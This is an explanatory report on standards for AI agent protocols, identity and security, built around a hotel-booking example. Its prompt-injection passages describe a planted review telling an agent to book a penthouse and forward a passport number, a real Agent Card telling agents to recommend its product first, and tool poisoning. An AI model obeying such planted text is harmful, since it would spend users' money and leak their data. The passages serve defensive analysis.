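# Technical standards for AI agent networking and security, and who should set them

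## Agents, standards and the bodies that write them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts in other systems to pursue a task, often for a person or organisation, called its principal. Technical standards for agents are written agreements about how agents connect to other software, how they prove their identity and permissions, and how anyone can check that a product works as promised. Government agencies, formal international organisations, open engineering communities and company-funded foundations are all writing such standards. Their work overlaps, and nobody has settled who should do which part.

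Hotel booking shows what the makers of AI agents have to agree on. Suppose Elena tells the agent on her phone to book a double room in Lisbon for three nights, at no more than €180 a night. The hotel has its own agent, from a different maker, which answers questions about rooms and takes reservations. Similar bookings have begun. By August 2026, Google's conversational search, AI Mode, was completing hotel bookings in the United States with ten partners (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*). The hotel remained the "merchant of record", the party that is legally the seller. Radisson and Motel 6 have been more cautious. In July they launched apps inside ChatGPT that help people find a room but don't take payment (Constantin, 2026, *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment*).

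### What the two agents must agree on

The two programs first need a protocol, a set of agreed rules for the messages they exchange. One example is the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google, Shopify and other companies are developing for purchases by agents. Under this protocol, the hotel publishes a profile, a file at a fixed place on its website that lists the functions its system supports and their versions. Elena's agent sends the address of its own profile with every request. The hotel's system compares the two profiles, keeps the functions that appear in both, and picks the latest version of each that both sides support. Versions are identified by date, so if the hotel supports booking functions from April and August and Elena's agent supports only April's, they use April's. If the two sides share no version of a function, the hotel's system drops it, and without the booking function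 Elena's agent cannot book a room.

The hotel branch of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), whose backers include Booking.com, Expedia, Hilton and Marriott, published a draft booking specification in September 2026. *Google Plans To Adopt UCP Draft Spec For AI Mode Hotel Booking* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google plans to adopt the draft in AI Mode over the coming months. Google was already taking bookings a month before the draft appeared. Agents can also use other protocols. A2A (Agent2Agent) lets one agent find another's abilities and hand it tasks, and MCP (Model Context Protocol) connects agents to tools and data. Lane (2026) found that Booking.com uses A2A to advertise its support for MCP, in *Booking.com Announces Its MCP Server In An A2A Card*. OpenAI has an Agentic Commerce Protocol, which its representative described at a panel in India that Digital Watch summarised in *U.S.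 AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A shared message format does not let the hotel verify whose agent is calling or whether Elena agreed to pay. For that, the hotel needs a credential, which is data, usually signed cryptographically, that proves who an agent is or what it may do. Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorisation establishes what they may do. At the front desk, a passport authenticates the guest, while a key card authorises whoever carries it to open room 412 until noon on Thursday. Elena's agent needs something like both because it acts by delegation, on limited authority that she has given it. The Universal Commerce Protocol uses OAuth for this, a framework for giving software limited access to an account, so the agent can use Elena's hotel account without knowing her password.

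An agent is not a legal person, so the hotel cannot sue or bill it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to a driver. The identity need not be public. The hotel might learn only that a real person answers for the agent, while a trusted intermediary keeps the name in case of a dispute.

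An intermediary of that sort is one example of a clearinghouse, a shared body that collects, checks and passes on reports, credential status or payments between parties that do not deal with each other directly. Card networks already do this for Elena's payments. The Universal Commerce Protocol has no central registry (a maintained list that links names to facts about agents, keys or flaws). Any agent with a published profile may approach any business without registering first, though businesses can add their own checks. A new agent or a small hotel therefore does not need anyone's permission to take part. But if an agent made four hundred false reservations in Lisbon last night, the protocol would not pass a warning from the last hotel to the next one.

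Chan and colleagues point out that communication protocols and agent identifiers are useful only if the other side recognises them, whereas tools for supervising an agent or undoing its mistakes help even a company that adopts them alone. This distinction is a reasonable first test of what needs a common standard. Elena's phone, for example, can ask her to confirm a purchase without any agreement with the hotel industry.

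### Keys, signatures and what they cannot prove

Most credentials use key pairs. A program generates two long, mathematically linked numbers, keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). To sign a message, it computes a signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the matching private key signed exactly this message. If someone changes a price in the message from €180 to €280 along the way, the check fails. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computing.

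A certificate is a statement, signed by a third party, that a given public key belongs to a given name. It is needed because a key alone does not show whose it is. Web browsers use certificates to confirm that they have reached the site named in the address bar. The Universal Commerce Protocol relies on the same system, since hotels and agent makers publish their keys on websites they control.

In the draft of the Universal Commerce Protocol, the name of each function includes the web domain of whoever defined it, and an agent must check that the definition comes from that domain. The draft calls the result "provenance, not trust". The check confirms where a definition came from but not that the domain's owner is honest, since a swindler can also own a domain and a valid certificate for it. To revoke a credential, meaning to cancel it before it expires, the owner deletes the key from the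 published list. However, both sides may keep copies of each other's profiles, so a hotel with yesterday's copy could go on accepting a stolen key until it fetches a new one.

Signatures also don't prevent prompt injection, in which text planted in material an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. The hotel's agent might pass along guest reviews, one of which tells any assistant reading it to book the penthouse and forward the guest's passport number. Every signature in the exchange would be genuine, but the assistant could still follow the review, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A narrow authorisation would still limit the damage, provided that software outside the model enforces the €180 ceiling.

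### Four kinds of document with one name

"Standard" can refer to documents that serve quite different purposes, so people arguing over who should write "the standard" for agents can easily have different kinds of document in mind.

An interface specification fixes the exact form of messages. The Universal Commerce Protocol's draft, for instance, expresses amounts in cents, so 18000 means €180. An agent that read the figure as whole euros would get a price of €18,000. The specification succeeds if two teams who have never met can use it to build programs that work together.

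Security guidelines are advice on how to build or run a system safely, and they usually leave people choices. NIST's digital identity guidelines are an example. Two hotels can follow the same guideline and still run systems that cannot exchange messages.

A management-system standard covers how an organisation is run rather than its software, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how often they review their own work. ISO/IEC 27001 does this for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. An outside auditor can certify a company against either. The certificate is evidence about the company's procedures, so a hotel chain could hold one even if a malicious review could manipulate its booking agent.

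Conformance tests check that a product does what a standard requires, so they need one of the other documents to test against. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119*, the US government's policy on using standards, lists forms of checking that range from a supplier's own declaration, through inspection and laboratory testing, to certification. It also lists accreditation, which covers the people who do the checking. The Office states no general preference among them.

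US law does little to separate these kinds. The Circular's definition of a standard covers guidelines, management practices, test methods and formats for exchanging information. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) draws a more useful distinction between technical interoperability, which is the connection of systems to each other, and regulatory interoperability, which is deliberate consistency between different authorities' rules, for example when several countries write the same standard into their regulations. Elena's booking depends on technical interoperability. A hotel chain with properties in forty countries would also want regulatory interoperability, and a certifiable management standard may help more with that than any message format.

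### Six bodies compared

Six bodies come up repeatedly in disputes over agents: the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the Linux Foundation, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) together with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO and the IEC count as one here because they run a joint committee for information technology. The Linux Foundation hosts open-source projects, including MCP and A2A.

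| Body | Legal nature | Who may take part | How a text wins approval | Free to read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Non-regulatory agency in the US Department of Commerce | NIST staff write; anyone may comment on drafts | NIST decides after public comment; the Secretary of Commerce approves mandatory federal standards | Yes |
| ISO/IEC | Two private associations in Geneva whose members are national bodies, one per country | Experts whom the national bodies nominate | Ballots of the national bodies | Mostly no; ISO, the IEC and their members sell the texts |
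| ITU | United Nations agency founded on a treaty | Member states, plus companies and universities that pay to join | Consensus among members; texts with regulatory implications go to the member states | Mostly yes |
| IETF | Open community without formal membership; a non-profit company handles its money and contracts | Anyone, as an individual | "Rough consensus" in a working group, then approval by a steering group | Yes |
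| W3C | Non-profit corporation with member organisations | Staff of paying members and invited experts; the public may comment | Consensus in a working group, then review by the members | Yes |
| Linux Foundation project | Project of a US non-profit trade association | Anyone may propose changes; funding companies often hold seats on the governing board | The project's maintainers or technical committee decide under its charter | Yes |

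NIST and the ITU are public bodies, but the other four cannot all be classed simply as private. ISO is a private association, yet governments cite its documents in law, and many people mistake it for part of the United Nations. Some of its members are government departments, including China's, while its American member, ANSI, is a private non-profit.

Government and private standards work overlap. When NIST revised the federal security requirements for cryptographic modules in 2019, it took most of the technical content from an ISO/IEC standard and added the government's own provisions. Federal employees also sit on private standards committees, where the Office of Management and Budget encourages them to vote and to join in governance on equal terms with other members.

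The Circular's test concerns procedure more than ownership. A "voluntary consensus standard" must come from a process that is open to interested parties, balanced so that no single interest dominates, fair in its handling of drafts and objections, and subject to appeal. The process must also end in consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. If the standard involves patents, the standards body needs a policy under which the patent owners license them on non-discriminatory terms, either free or at a reasonable royalty.

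A specification can therefore be private, free to read and open to outside contributors, and still fall short. The Universal Commerce Protocol is an example of how hard this is to judge from outside. Handa (2026), in slides on W3C's website, counts over 500 proposed changes from at least 112 contributors since January, which is decent evidence of openness but does not show whether one interest dominates. The project's website credits many companies as co-developers, while Google, in its *Frequently Asked Questions* for hotels, calls the protocol "our new open standard" and writes that "we built it".

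### The American legal starting point

These definitions matter because they decide what federal agencies should buy and cite. The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires all federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. Agencies must also consult those bodies, and take part in their work where that serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. An agency may depart from the rule if following it would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical", but its head must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget, which sends Congress a yearly summary. President Clinton signed the Act on 7 March 1996, according to NIST's *NTTAA Reports*. The Act continued a policy change from the 1980s that, according to the Department of Energy's *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*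 page, turned the executive branch from "a developer of internal standards to a customer of external standards".

The 2016 revision of Circular A-119 instructs agencies to prefer consensus standards to "government-unique" ones, which the government develops for its own use and private firms generally ignore unless a rule or contract requires them. Agencies have a wide exception for consensus standards they judge impractical. A standard counts as impractical if it would be inadequate or inefficient for the agency's purpose, or merely less useful than another standard.

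Two further provisions matter for agents because the technology is moving faster than most committees. If no suitable consensus standard exists, an agency may use a suitable standard from elsewhere, ask a standards organisation to develop one, or write its own. If a consensus standard exists but is impractical, the agency should consider standards already in wide commercial use before it turns to a government-unique one. A protocol that spread because developers liked it can therefore enter federal procurement without a committee's approval.

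Under World Trade Organization rules, countries must generally base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist and would work. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade does not list the bodies whose standards qualify. US policy, as described in the Circular, instead uses principles for developing international standards that a WTO committee adopted in 2000, so an IETF document could qualify as well as an ISO one.

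None of this binds private companies. The Act and the Circular govern federal agencies, and NIST coordinates those agencies' standards work but does not control how other agencies do it, according to the guide *U.S. Standards System*. Digital Watch reports that officials presenting a federal initiative on agent standards at the India panel in February 2026 also described it as voluntary and consensus-based.

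There are four main views on who should lead. Those who favour a government agency want a neutral author with no product to sell, and they believe NIST already has the cryptographers, the testing programmes and the trust of federal buyers. Supporters of ISO, the IEC and the ITU reply that agents cross borders, and that governments are more likely to write a standard into law if their national representatives had a vote on it. Advocates of the IETF, W3C and the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that develops login standards, would leave the decisions to engineers who work in public on free documents, because that is how the web got many of the security protocols that agents already use. The fourth camp backs industry foundations and the companies behind them, arguing that agents today run on their protocols and that the people who maintain those protocols can fix a fault in weeks.

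## How agents connect to tools and to each other

Some jobs need both MCP, for using tools, and A2A, for handing tasks to other agents. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant manager's agent that reads the stock list through MCP, gets quotes from suppliers' agents through A2A, and checks out through the Universal Commerce Protocol.

### An MCP exchange, step by step

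MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects a client to a server. The server is a program that offers tools. The client is the part of the agent's software that sends requests to servers and passes the replies to the language model. Suppose the Lisbon hotel runs an MCP server with one tool for searching rooms and another for booking them. The current version of the specification dates from 28 July 2026. Under its rules, which Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives in detail for listing and calling, the exchange goes like this:

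1. Elena's agent sends a web request to the hotel's server. Every request states the protocol version and the optional features that the client supports, and normally the name of the client software. The agent may begin by asking which versions and features the server supports, or go straight to the tools. If the server doesn't support the agent's version, it returns an error.
2. The agent requests the list of tools. For each one, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs that the tool accepts, such as an arrival date and a number of nights. The reply also states how long the agent may reuse the list before fetching it again.
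3. The client passes the descriptions to the model, which chooses the booking tool. The client then sends the tool's name and the inputs: a double room, three nights, no more than €180 a night.
4. The server returns the result as text, structured data or both. If the arrival date has already passed, the result contains an error message that the model can use to correct the date and try again. If the server needs something more, such as Elena's consent to the cancellation terms, it returns a question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

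Under the previous version, from November 2025, connecting took longer because client and server first had to exchange versions and features in a handshake. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client repeated in every later request. Vaswani (2026) notes in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that sessions were optional. But a busy service runs many copies of its server, and a session tied the agent to the copy that had started the session unless all the copies shared a session store. The July 2026 version removed the handshake and sessions, so any copy can answer any request. Developers who had relied on session identifiers had to change their code. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software libraries, which gives some idea of how much software a breaking change can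 affect.

The hotel's server still has to remember which room Elena was looking at. It can now use a handle, a label such as "bsk_a1b2c3" that the server returns as part of an ordinary result and the model sends back with the next call. Someone else might get hold of the label, so the server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use it. Akamai, a security company that reviewed the new version before its release, concluded that it leaves developers to build such security boundaries themselves.

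### Handing a task to another agent

A2A starts with an Agent Card, a file that an agent's operator publishes at a fixed path on its web domain. The card gives the agent's name, a description, its skills, and any login it requires. It also lists, in order of preference, the addresses and message formats that other agents can use to reach the agent. The caller uses the first option it supports.

Elena's agent reads the hotel agent's card and sends a message asking for the room. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines the unit of work as a task. The hotel's agent can answer a simple question directly, but for a booking it would normally create a task and return an identifier for it. The task moves through a fixed set of states. It may be in progress, or on hold because the hotel's agent needs more information or an authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or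 rejected. In the meantime, Elena's agent can check the status periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or give the hotel's agent an address to send them to.

The result is an artifact, here a booking confirmation. A finished task accepts no more messages, so if Elena also wants a transfer from the airport, her agent has to start a new task. It can attach the same context identifier, a label that groups related tasks and messages, so that the hotel's agent can tell the transfer goes with the booking. A2A tracks continuing work in the protocol itself, whereas MCP's core now leaves that to each server. MCP has an optional extension for long-running tasks.

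The hotel's agent does not reveal how it works. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the caller gets a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but never sees the other agent's model, tools or plan. Companies can therefore cooperate without showing each other their systems.

### What a shared protocol saves

Without a shared protocol, connecting 50 agents to 200 tools takes a separate connector for every pair, or 10,000 connectors (50 × 200). With a shared protocol, each agent and each tool implements it once, which takes 250 implementations (50 + 200). *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu et al., 2026) presents MCP as a response to this "N × M" problem. The same reasoning applies to A2A, which connects agents to each other. Connecting 50 agents would take 1,225 pairwise connectors without a shared protocol, but only 50 implementations with one.

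The figure of 10,000 applies only if every agent needs every tool. If each agent needs only three, 150 connectors are enough, fewer than the 250 implementations the protocol requires. If implementing the protocol takes about as much work as writing one connector, the protocol saves work once the average agent uses more than five tools.

The figure of 250 holds only if everyone uses the same version of the same protocol. If everyone had to support two rival protocols, they would need 500 implementations, still only a twentieth of 10,000. Most of the saving therefore comes from having few protocols, and going from two to one adds little. New versions also create work. Version 1.0 of A2A, which was frozen in March 2026, broke every program that read the earlier format, and Ghumare reports that the official JavaScript library took another four months to support it.

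A shared protocol also solves less of the problem than the sum suggests. Two hotels can both use MCP and still offer booking tools with different names, inputs and cancellation terms, and the model has to work out the differences from the descriptions. The protocol doesn't reduce the number of decisions about access either, because someone may still have to decide for each of the 10,000 pairs whether the agent may use the tool. Xiong and colleagues write that "capability exposure is easy to standardize, but trust is not."

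### Finding an agent

Discovery means finding out which agents exist, what they can do and how to reach them. Inside one company, this is mostly routine. An administrator keeps a list of approved agents and tools, which share a login system. If two of them do the same job, someone can ask the teams that built them about the overlap.

An agent looking for another company's Agent Card can use the fixed path only if it already knows the domain. A2A has no standard registry, so each user must choose a catalogue or build one. It also has no common vocabulary for skills, which are described in free text with names, tags and examples. One hotel might list "room reservation" and another "stay planning", and a caller would need a language model or a hand-made table to tell whether they offer the same service.

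Searching the whole web is not currently a practical substitute. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards, about one in 116,000. This suggests that the open web of agents that can find each other is still tiny. The probe would have missed private agents and cards at other locations, so it doesn't measure how widely companies use A2A internally.

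MCP's public registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026). Anyone can publish there, and it has far fewer safeguards than older software registries, which have had years to add signatures, proof of origin and automatic malware checks.

### Longer chains

Suppose the hotel's agent asks a taxi firm's agent to arrange an airport transfer, and the taxi firm's agent calls a payment tool. Each link can follow A2A or MCP, but neither protocol gives Elena control over the whole chain.

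If the taxi waits at the wrong terminal, Elena's agent may have only the hotel agent's report that the task was completed. Xiong and colleagues point out that A2A's secrecy, which attracts companies, also makes it harder to find faults and assign liability. A2A lets an agent pause a task to request authorisation, but the pause doesn't grant permission. Each agent in the chain can pass the request back until it reaches Elena. Any credential should be sent through a separate channel, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read it. How much the taxi firm can do on Elena's behalf depends on credentials such as OAuth tokens, which come from outside both protocols.

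Audit records have gaps for similar reasons. Some MCP servers forward the caller's access token to another service, whose log then shows the caller as the one who acted. Kraishan estimates that about 0.5% of the servers in his study do this. The July version of MCP standardizes the names of the fields that carry a tracing number between systems, so engineers can trace a call across several of them. This works only if every company passes the number on, keeps its logs and shares them, and a dispute over money gives at least one company a reason not to.

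Cancelling is harder still. A2A includes a request to cancel a task, but success is "not guaranteed", because the work may be finished or too far along to stop. The request also covers only one task at one agent. The hotel's agent and the taxi firm's agent have separate identifiers for their tasks, and Elena's agent may know only the hotel's, so her cancellation may reach the taxi firm only if the hotel's agent passes it on. A status of "cancelled" describes the hotel's task and may not describe the taxi's. If the payment has already gone through, she needs a refund, which is a different operation.

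According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, a client that loses the connection before the reply arrives must send the request again under a new number. If the hotel has already made the booking, its server needs its own way to detect the repeated request, or Elena ends up with two rooms.

### How misleading text gets through

In an MCP exchange, outside text reaches the model in the tool descriptions (step two) and the results (step four). A malicious guest review would arrive with the results. A misleading description would arrive earlier, before the agent has used the tool, and A2A's Agent Cards have the same weakness. Software can check that a description is present and in the right format, but this doesn't establish whether the description is true or contains an instruction for the model. The description is still necessary because the model uses it to choose a tool.

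Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found a real case in the card of a cryptocurrency analysis service, which stated that its product "should be the top recommendation" when other agents recommended such tools. Two people independently labelled all 310 cards and judged only this one malicious, with another 27 suspicious and 282 harmless. They read only the text and did not test what the agents did. A signature would not have helped, since the card was presumably just as its publisher intended.

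MCP's specification addresses this risk with requirements, marked "must", and recommendations, marked "should". A client must treat a tool's annotations, which describe how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A person should also be able to refuse any call, but because this is only a recommendation, a product can conform without ever asking Elena for approval.

Agents can do more harm now that they have moved from looking things up to changing them. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that act on outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool use.

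### What the measurements show

Kraishan downloaded the code of 14,353 servers from the MCP registry and searched it for patterns that indicate known weaknesses. He checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand, and only 56% were real. The most common weakness by far was a server open to the network without proper access controls. The scanner flagged this in 9.6% of servers, or about 6.8% after correction for false alarms. He did not run the servers or try to break into them.

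Live servers may well be less protected. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a scan by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers reachable over the public internet, most of which did not use OAuth. This result and the registry figure aren't directly comparable, since many servers in the registry run only on a user's own computer. Some servers, such as one that reports the weather, may not need a login.

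Kraishan found no case of tool poisoning, meaning hidden instructions in a tool's description. This is mildly reassuring, since much of the discussion of MCP security is about that attack. But his scanner recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories he fetched, and it could not detect instructions in disguised wording.

More worryingly, Kraishan found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description or destination at least once while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these changes were probably ordinary edits. But 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name, and the protocol would not warn a client that had already installed one. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but he is concerned that neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a company changing its hosting provider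 from an attacker taking over the name. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so a booking tool could start doing something else without leaving any trace there.

### What a better specification could fix

Better rules can remove weaknesses that come from missing or ambiguous information. Akamai credits the July version of MCP with ending unsolicited prompts from servers to users and the hijacking of protocol sessions. Another rule covers requests that name a tool in both the body and a header, which a company's security filter can read quickly. If the two names differ, the filter might approve one tool while the server runs another. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) lists such mismatches among the risks that Akamai found, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the release candidate says that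 servers reject mismatched requests.

Kraishan's proposals would also work as rules. He wants the registry to record each version of a tool's definition, and clients to ask for consent again when a server moves to a new host. Signatures on A2A's Agent Cards are now optional, and the protocol's maintainers could make them compulsory. The maintainers could also define a cancellation that passes down the chain of agents and returns a report from each one. Elena still couldn't call back a taxi that had already left, but she would know that it had gone.

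Servers are left open mainly because of default settings. Kraishan traces much of the exposure to templates and frameworks that accept connections from anywhere or turn authentication off. Framework maintainers could change these defaults without waiting for a standards body, and a conformance test could catch developers who change them back.

Prompt injection is different because the weakness lies in the model. A specification can require narrow permissions, or Elena's approval before a payment, but it cannot guarantee that the model will ignore instructions written into a hotel review.

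A second model can screen the text first, but the results depend heavily on which model is used. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine on the 310 real cards. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that people had marked as suspicious or malicious, and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 129 of the 282 harmless cards, which would shut out nearly half of the harmless agents. On a separate set of artificial attacks, the detection rate ranged from 26% to 92%. A standards body could usefully publish a shared set of test cards and a common way to report both kinds of error. A fixed pass mark would be harder to justify, because attackers can keep rewording their cards until the filter lets them through.

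## Credentials for agents: who is acting, for whom and with what permission

Many agents sign in with credentials that belong to someone else. Elena might give her agent the password to her travel account. A company might copy one API key, a long secret string that a program sends with each request, into every agent it runs. The service then can't tell the agent from the person, or one agent from another, and the agent can do everything the password or key allows. If Elena wants to cut off her agent's access, she has to change her password.

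*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations use shared API keys for their agents, while only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, calls fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agents. Anyone who copies such a key can use it, it doesn't identify who is using it, and it usually stays valid for a long time because replacing it is troublesome.

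### A $400 trip, token by token

OAuth gives the agent a token instead of the user's password. Suppose Elena lets her agent spend up to $400 on a Chicago hotel and an airport transfer through a travel site where she has an account. The site shows her its own login page, where she signs in and approves the limit. It then sends the agent a one-time code. The agent proves its identity to the site and exchanges the code for an access token, a short signed file that it presents with each request.

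The agent books a room for $310 and asks a transport company's agent to book the transfer. If it forwarded its own token, the second agent could use the full $400 permission. OAuth has a better method, token exchange, which the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693. An agent sends its token to the authorisation server, which issues tokens, and asks for a new one with a different recipient and a smaller permission. In this example, the travel site runs that server, and all the companies accept its tokens.

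| Field | Elena's agent to the travel site | Elena's agent to the transfer agent | Transfer agent to the taxi firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | Elena | Elena | Elena |
| Acting party (`client_id` or `act`) | Elena's agent | Elena's agent | Transfer agent, with Elena's agent listed behind it |
| Audience (`aud`) | Travel site | Transfer agent | Taxi firm |
| Permission (`scope`) | Book a hotel and a transfer, up to $400 | Arrange one transfer, up to $60 | Book one ride at $52 |
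| Expiry (`exp`) | 3:00 pm | 2:15 pm | 2:12 pm |

The table describes the fields in ordinary words. In a real token, the scope is a list of short labels, which works better for "may book transfers" than for "up to $60". The IETF has a separate standard for permissions that include amounts.

Elena remains the subject throughout, while the acting party changes. If the last token listed only Elena, the taxi firm would think it was dealing with her directly. If it listed only the transfer agent, the firm wouldn't know whose ride it was.

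Each delegation should pass on less authority than the one before. Otsuka and colleagues make this a strict rule, under which every delegation must narrow the set of permitted actions. RFC 8693 allows an authorisation server to apply this rule but leaves the decision to the server's policy.

Even if every token is strictly narrower than the original, together they can exceed Elena's budget. Her agent could hand out ten tokens for $60 each, which would permit $600 of spending. Someone has to keep a running total, and the obvious candidates are the travel site and her card issuer.

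The taxi firm also has to rely on the travel site for the record of earlier actors, because those agents don't sign their entries. Under RFC 8693, the firm should base its decision on the current actor and treat the earlier ones as information only. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that nobody has deployed a standard for verifying a chain of delegations. Products that handle a single delegation are on sale. For example, FusionAuth, which makes login software, added RFC 8693 exchange for agents acting on behalf of users in version 1.70.

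If the taxi firm has its own authorisation server, Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the transfer agent first obtain a signed grant addressed to that server, then exchange it there for a token. This works only if the taxi firm already trusts the travel site's signature, which is a poor assumption unless the two companies are business partners.

A large taxi firm might pass the request through several of its own programs, and a token copied into a log file along the way could be stolen. Kasselman and colleagues therefore suggest exchanging the original token on arrival for a transaction token, which is tied to this one ride, so a thief couldn't use it to raise the fare or book another car.

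Now suppose the ride costs $75. Elena's agent could ask her on its own screen and carry on when she taps "yes". Kasselman and colleagues don't accept that tap as authorisation, because the authorisation server has to make the decision and issue a matching grant. The server could send a request straight to Elena's phone, outside the agent's control. They concede that the existing OpenID standard for such requests fits badly when an agent needs approval mid-task. Otsuka and colleagues are more pessimistic, and think this kind of approval cannot keep up with how fast agents act.

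The draft also leaves out the earlier step of turning "get me to Chicago for under $400" into a list of permissions. If a language model does this and requests broader permissions than the task needs, the server will enforce them as written. Elena's best chance to catch the mistake is on the approval page, which she may not read closely.

The IETF's OAuth working group is looking at some of these problems. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of meetings in September and October at which the group examined whether OAuth's older assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. The proposals under discussion are at different stages, and discussion by the group doesn't make any of them a standard.

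### Proving which program is calling

When Elena's agent traded the one-time code for a token, it had to prove its own identity. Using a fixed secret for this would create the same problem as the API key. Engineers who run large computer systems already have an alternative called workload identity, where a workload is a running program.

The most widely used standard for identifying running programs, or workloads, is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). It gives each workload an identifier that looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://travelapp.example/agents/booking`. Before issuing a credential, a separate component checks details such as which machine the workload runs on and how the operator configured it. If the checks succeed, the workload receives a short-lived certificate or signed token and a new key. This process repeats automatically before the credential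 expires, so nobody has to store a permanent secret.

An IETF working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) is extending this approach to programs that run across several systems. Two programs can show each other certificates when they open an encrypted connection, but many companies place a proxy between them that ends the connection and opens another, so the receiving program sees the proxy's identity instead of the sender's. WIMSE addresses this by signing the messages themselves. The agent sends its identity token along with a proof, made with its private key, that states the intended recipient and an expiry time. Someone who steals only the token cannot produce new proofs, but someone who copies the whole message might replay it, so the recipient also has to check for repeats.

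A valid workload credential proves that a particular program, running in a place its operator approved, holds the right key. It doesn't show whom the program is working for or what that person permitted. Otsuka and colleagues call SPIFFE and WIMSE the most mature part of agent identity, but add that these standards authenticate "the container and not the content". The same configuration can run as thousands of copies at once. SPIFFE can distinguish the copies, but they will all follow the same bad instruction if they read it.

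Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, combine these pieces in a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). They deliberately propose no new protocol. Workload identity establishes which agent is calling, OAuth establishes what it may do and for whom, and monitoring allows that permission to be withdrawn. Each layer depends on the ones below it. The WIMSE group has since taken on the work.

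AIMS is a plan for combining other standards, so it doesn't prove anything by itself. Its most useful requirement may be the audit log. For every decision, the log must record the agent, the person or system it acted for, the tool, the action, the time and the outcome, in a form that reveals tampering. A company that follows the plan could reconstruct how Elena came to have a $52 taxi, provided the others in the chain shared their logs.

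Kasselman and colleagues complain that people keep reinventing existing mechanisms, and the IETF's list of drafts gives them some support. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) is a separate proposal for using WIMSE with agents. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), whose co-authors include people from Anthropic and OpenAI, covers a narrower problem. An administrator who wants a company's agents to use an outside service may currently have to set up each agent there individually. Under the grant, the administrator tells the service once to trust the platform that hosts the agents, and the platform then vouches for each agent under an identifier that it never reuses. The draft covers agents acting on their own behalf, so Elena's permission would have to come from something else.

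### Two proposals named AAuth, and signed web requests

*Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) distinguishes two unrelated proposals that are both called AAuth. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, proposed one, which is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White proposed the other, which would extend OAuth.

Early drafts of Hardt's proposal gave every agent its own key pair and had it sign each request, so that a service could recognise an agent that had never registered with it. This would suit Elena's agent when it contacts a hotel for the first time. The signature proves that the request came from the holder of a certain key, but the hotel still has to decide whether that agent deserves access. A key it has never seen before provides little information for that decision.

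Rosenberg and White began with agents that talk to people by telephone or text message, where there is no browser to show a login page. In their early draft, the agent asked for details such as a name and date of birth and exchanged them for a token. This proves only that somebody supplied details matching a customer's, so a thief who had bought that customer's data might pass. Using a language model adds the risk that the agent might make up a detail and match the wrong customer.

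The Web Bot Auth working group deals with ordinary websites, which now recognise automated visitors mainly by network address, by the name the visitor gives, or by a shared key. Anyone can copy the name, and long lists of addresses are hard to maintain. The IETF's *WG Action* (2025) announced the group, whose job is to standardise cryptographic authentication instead. The agent signs its web request, and the site checks the signature against the operator's public key.

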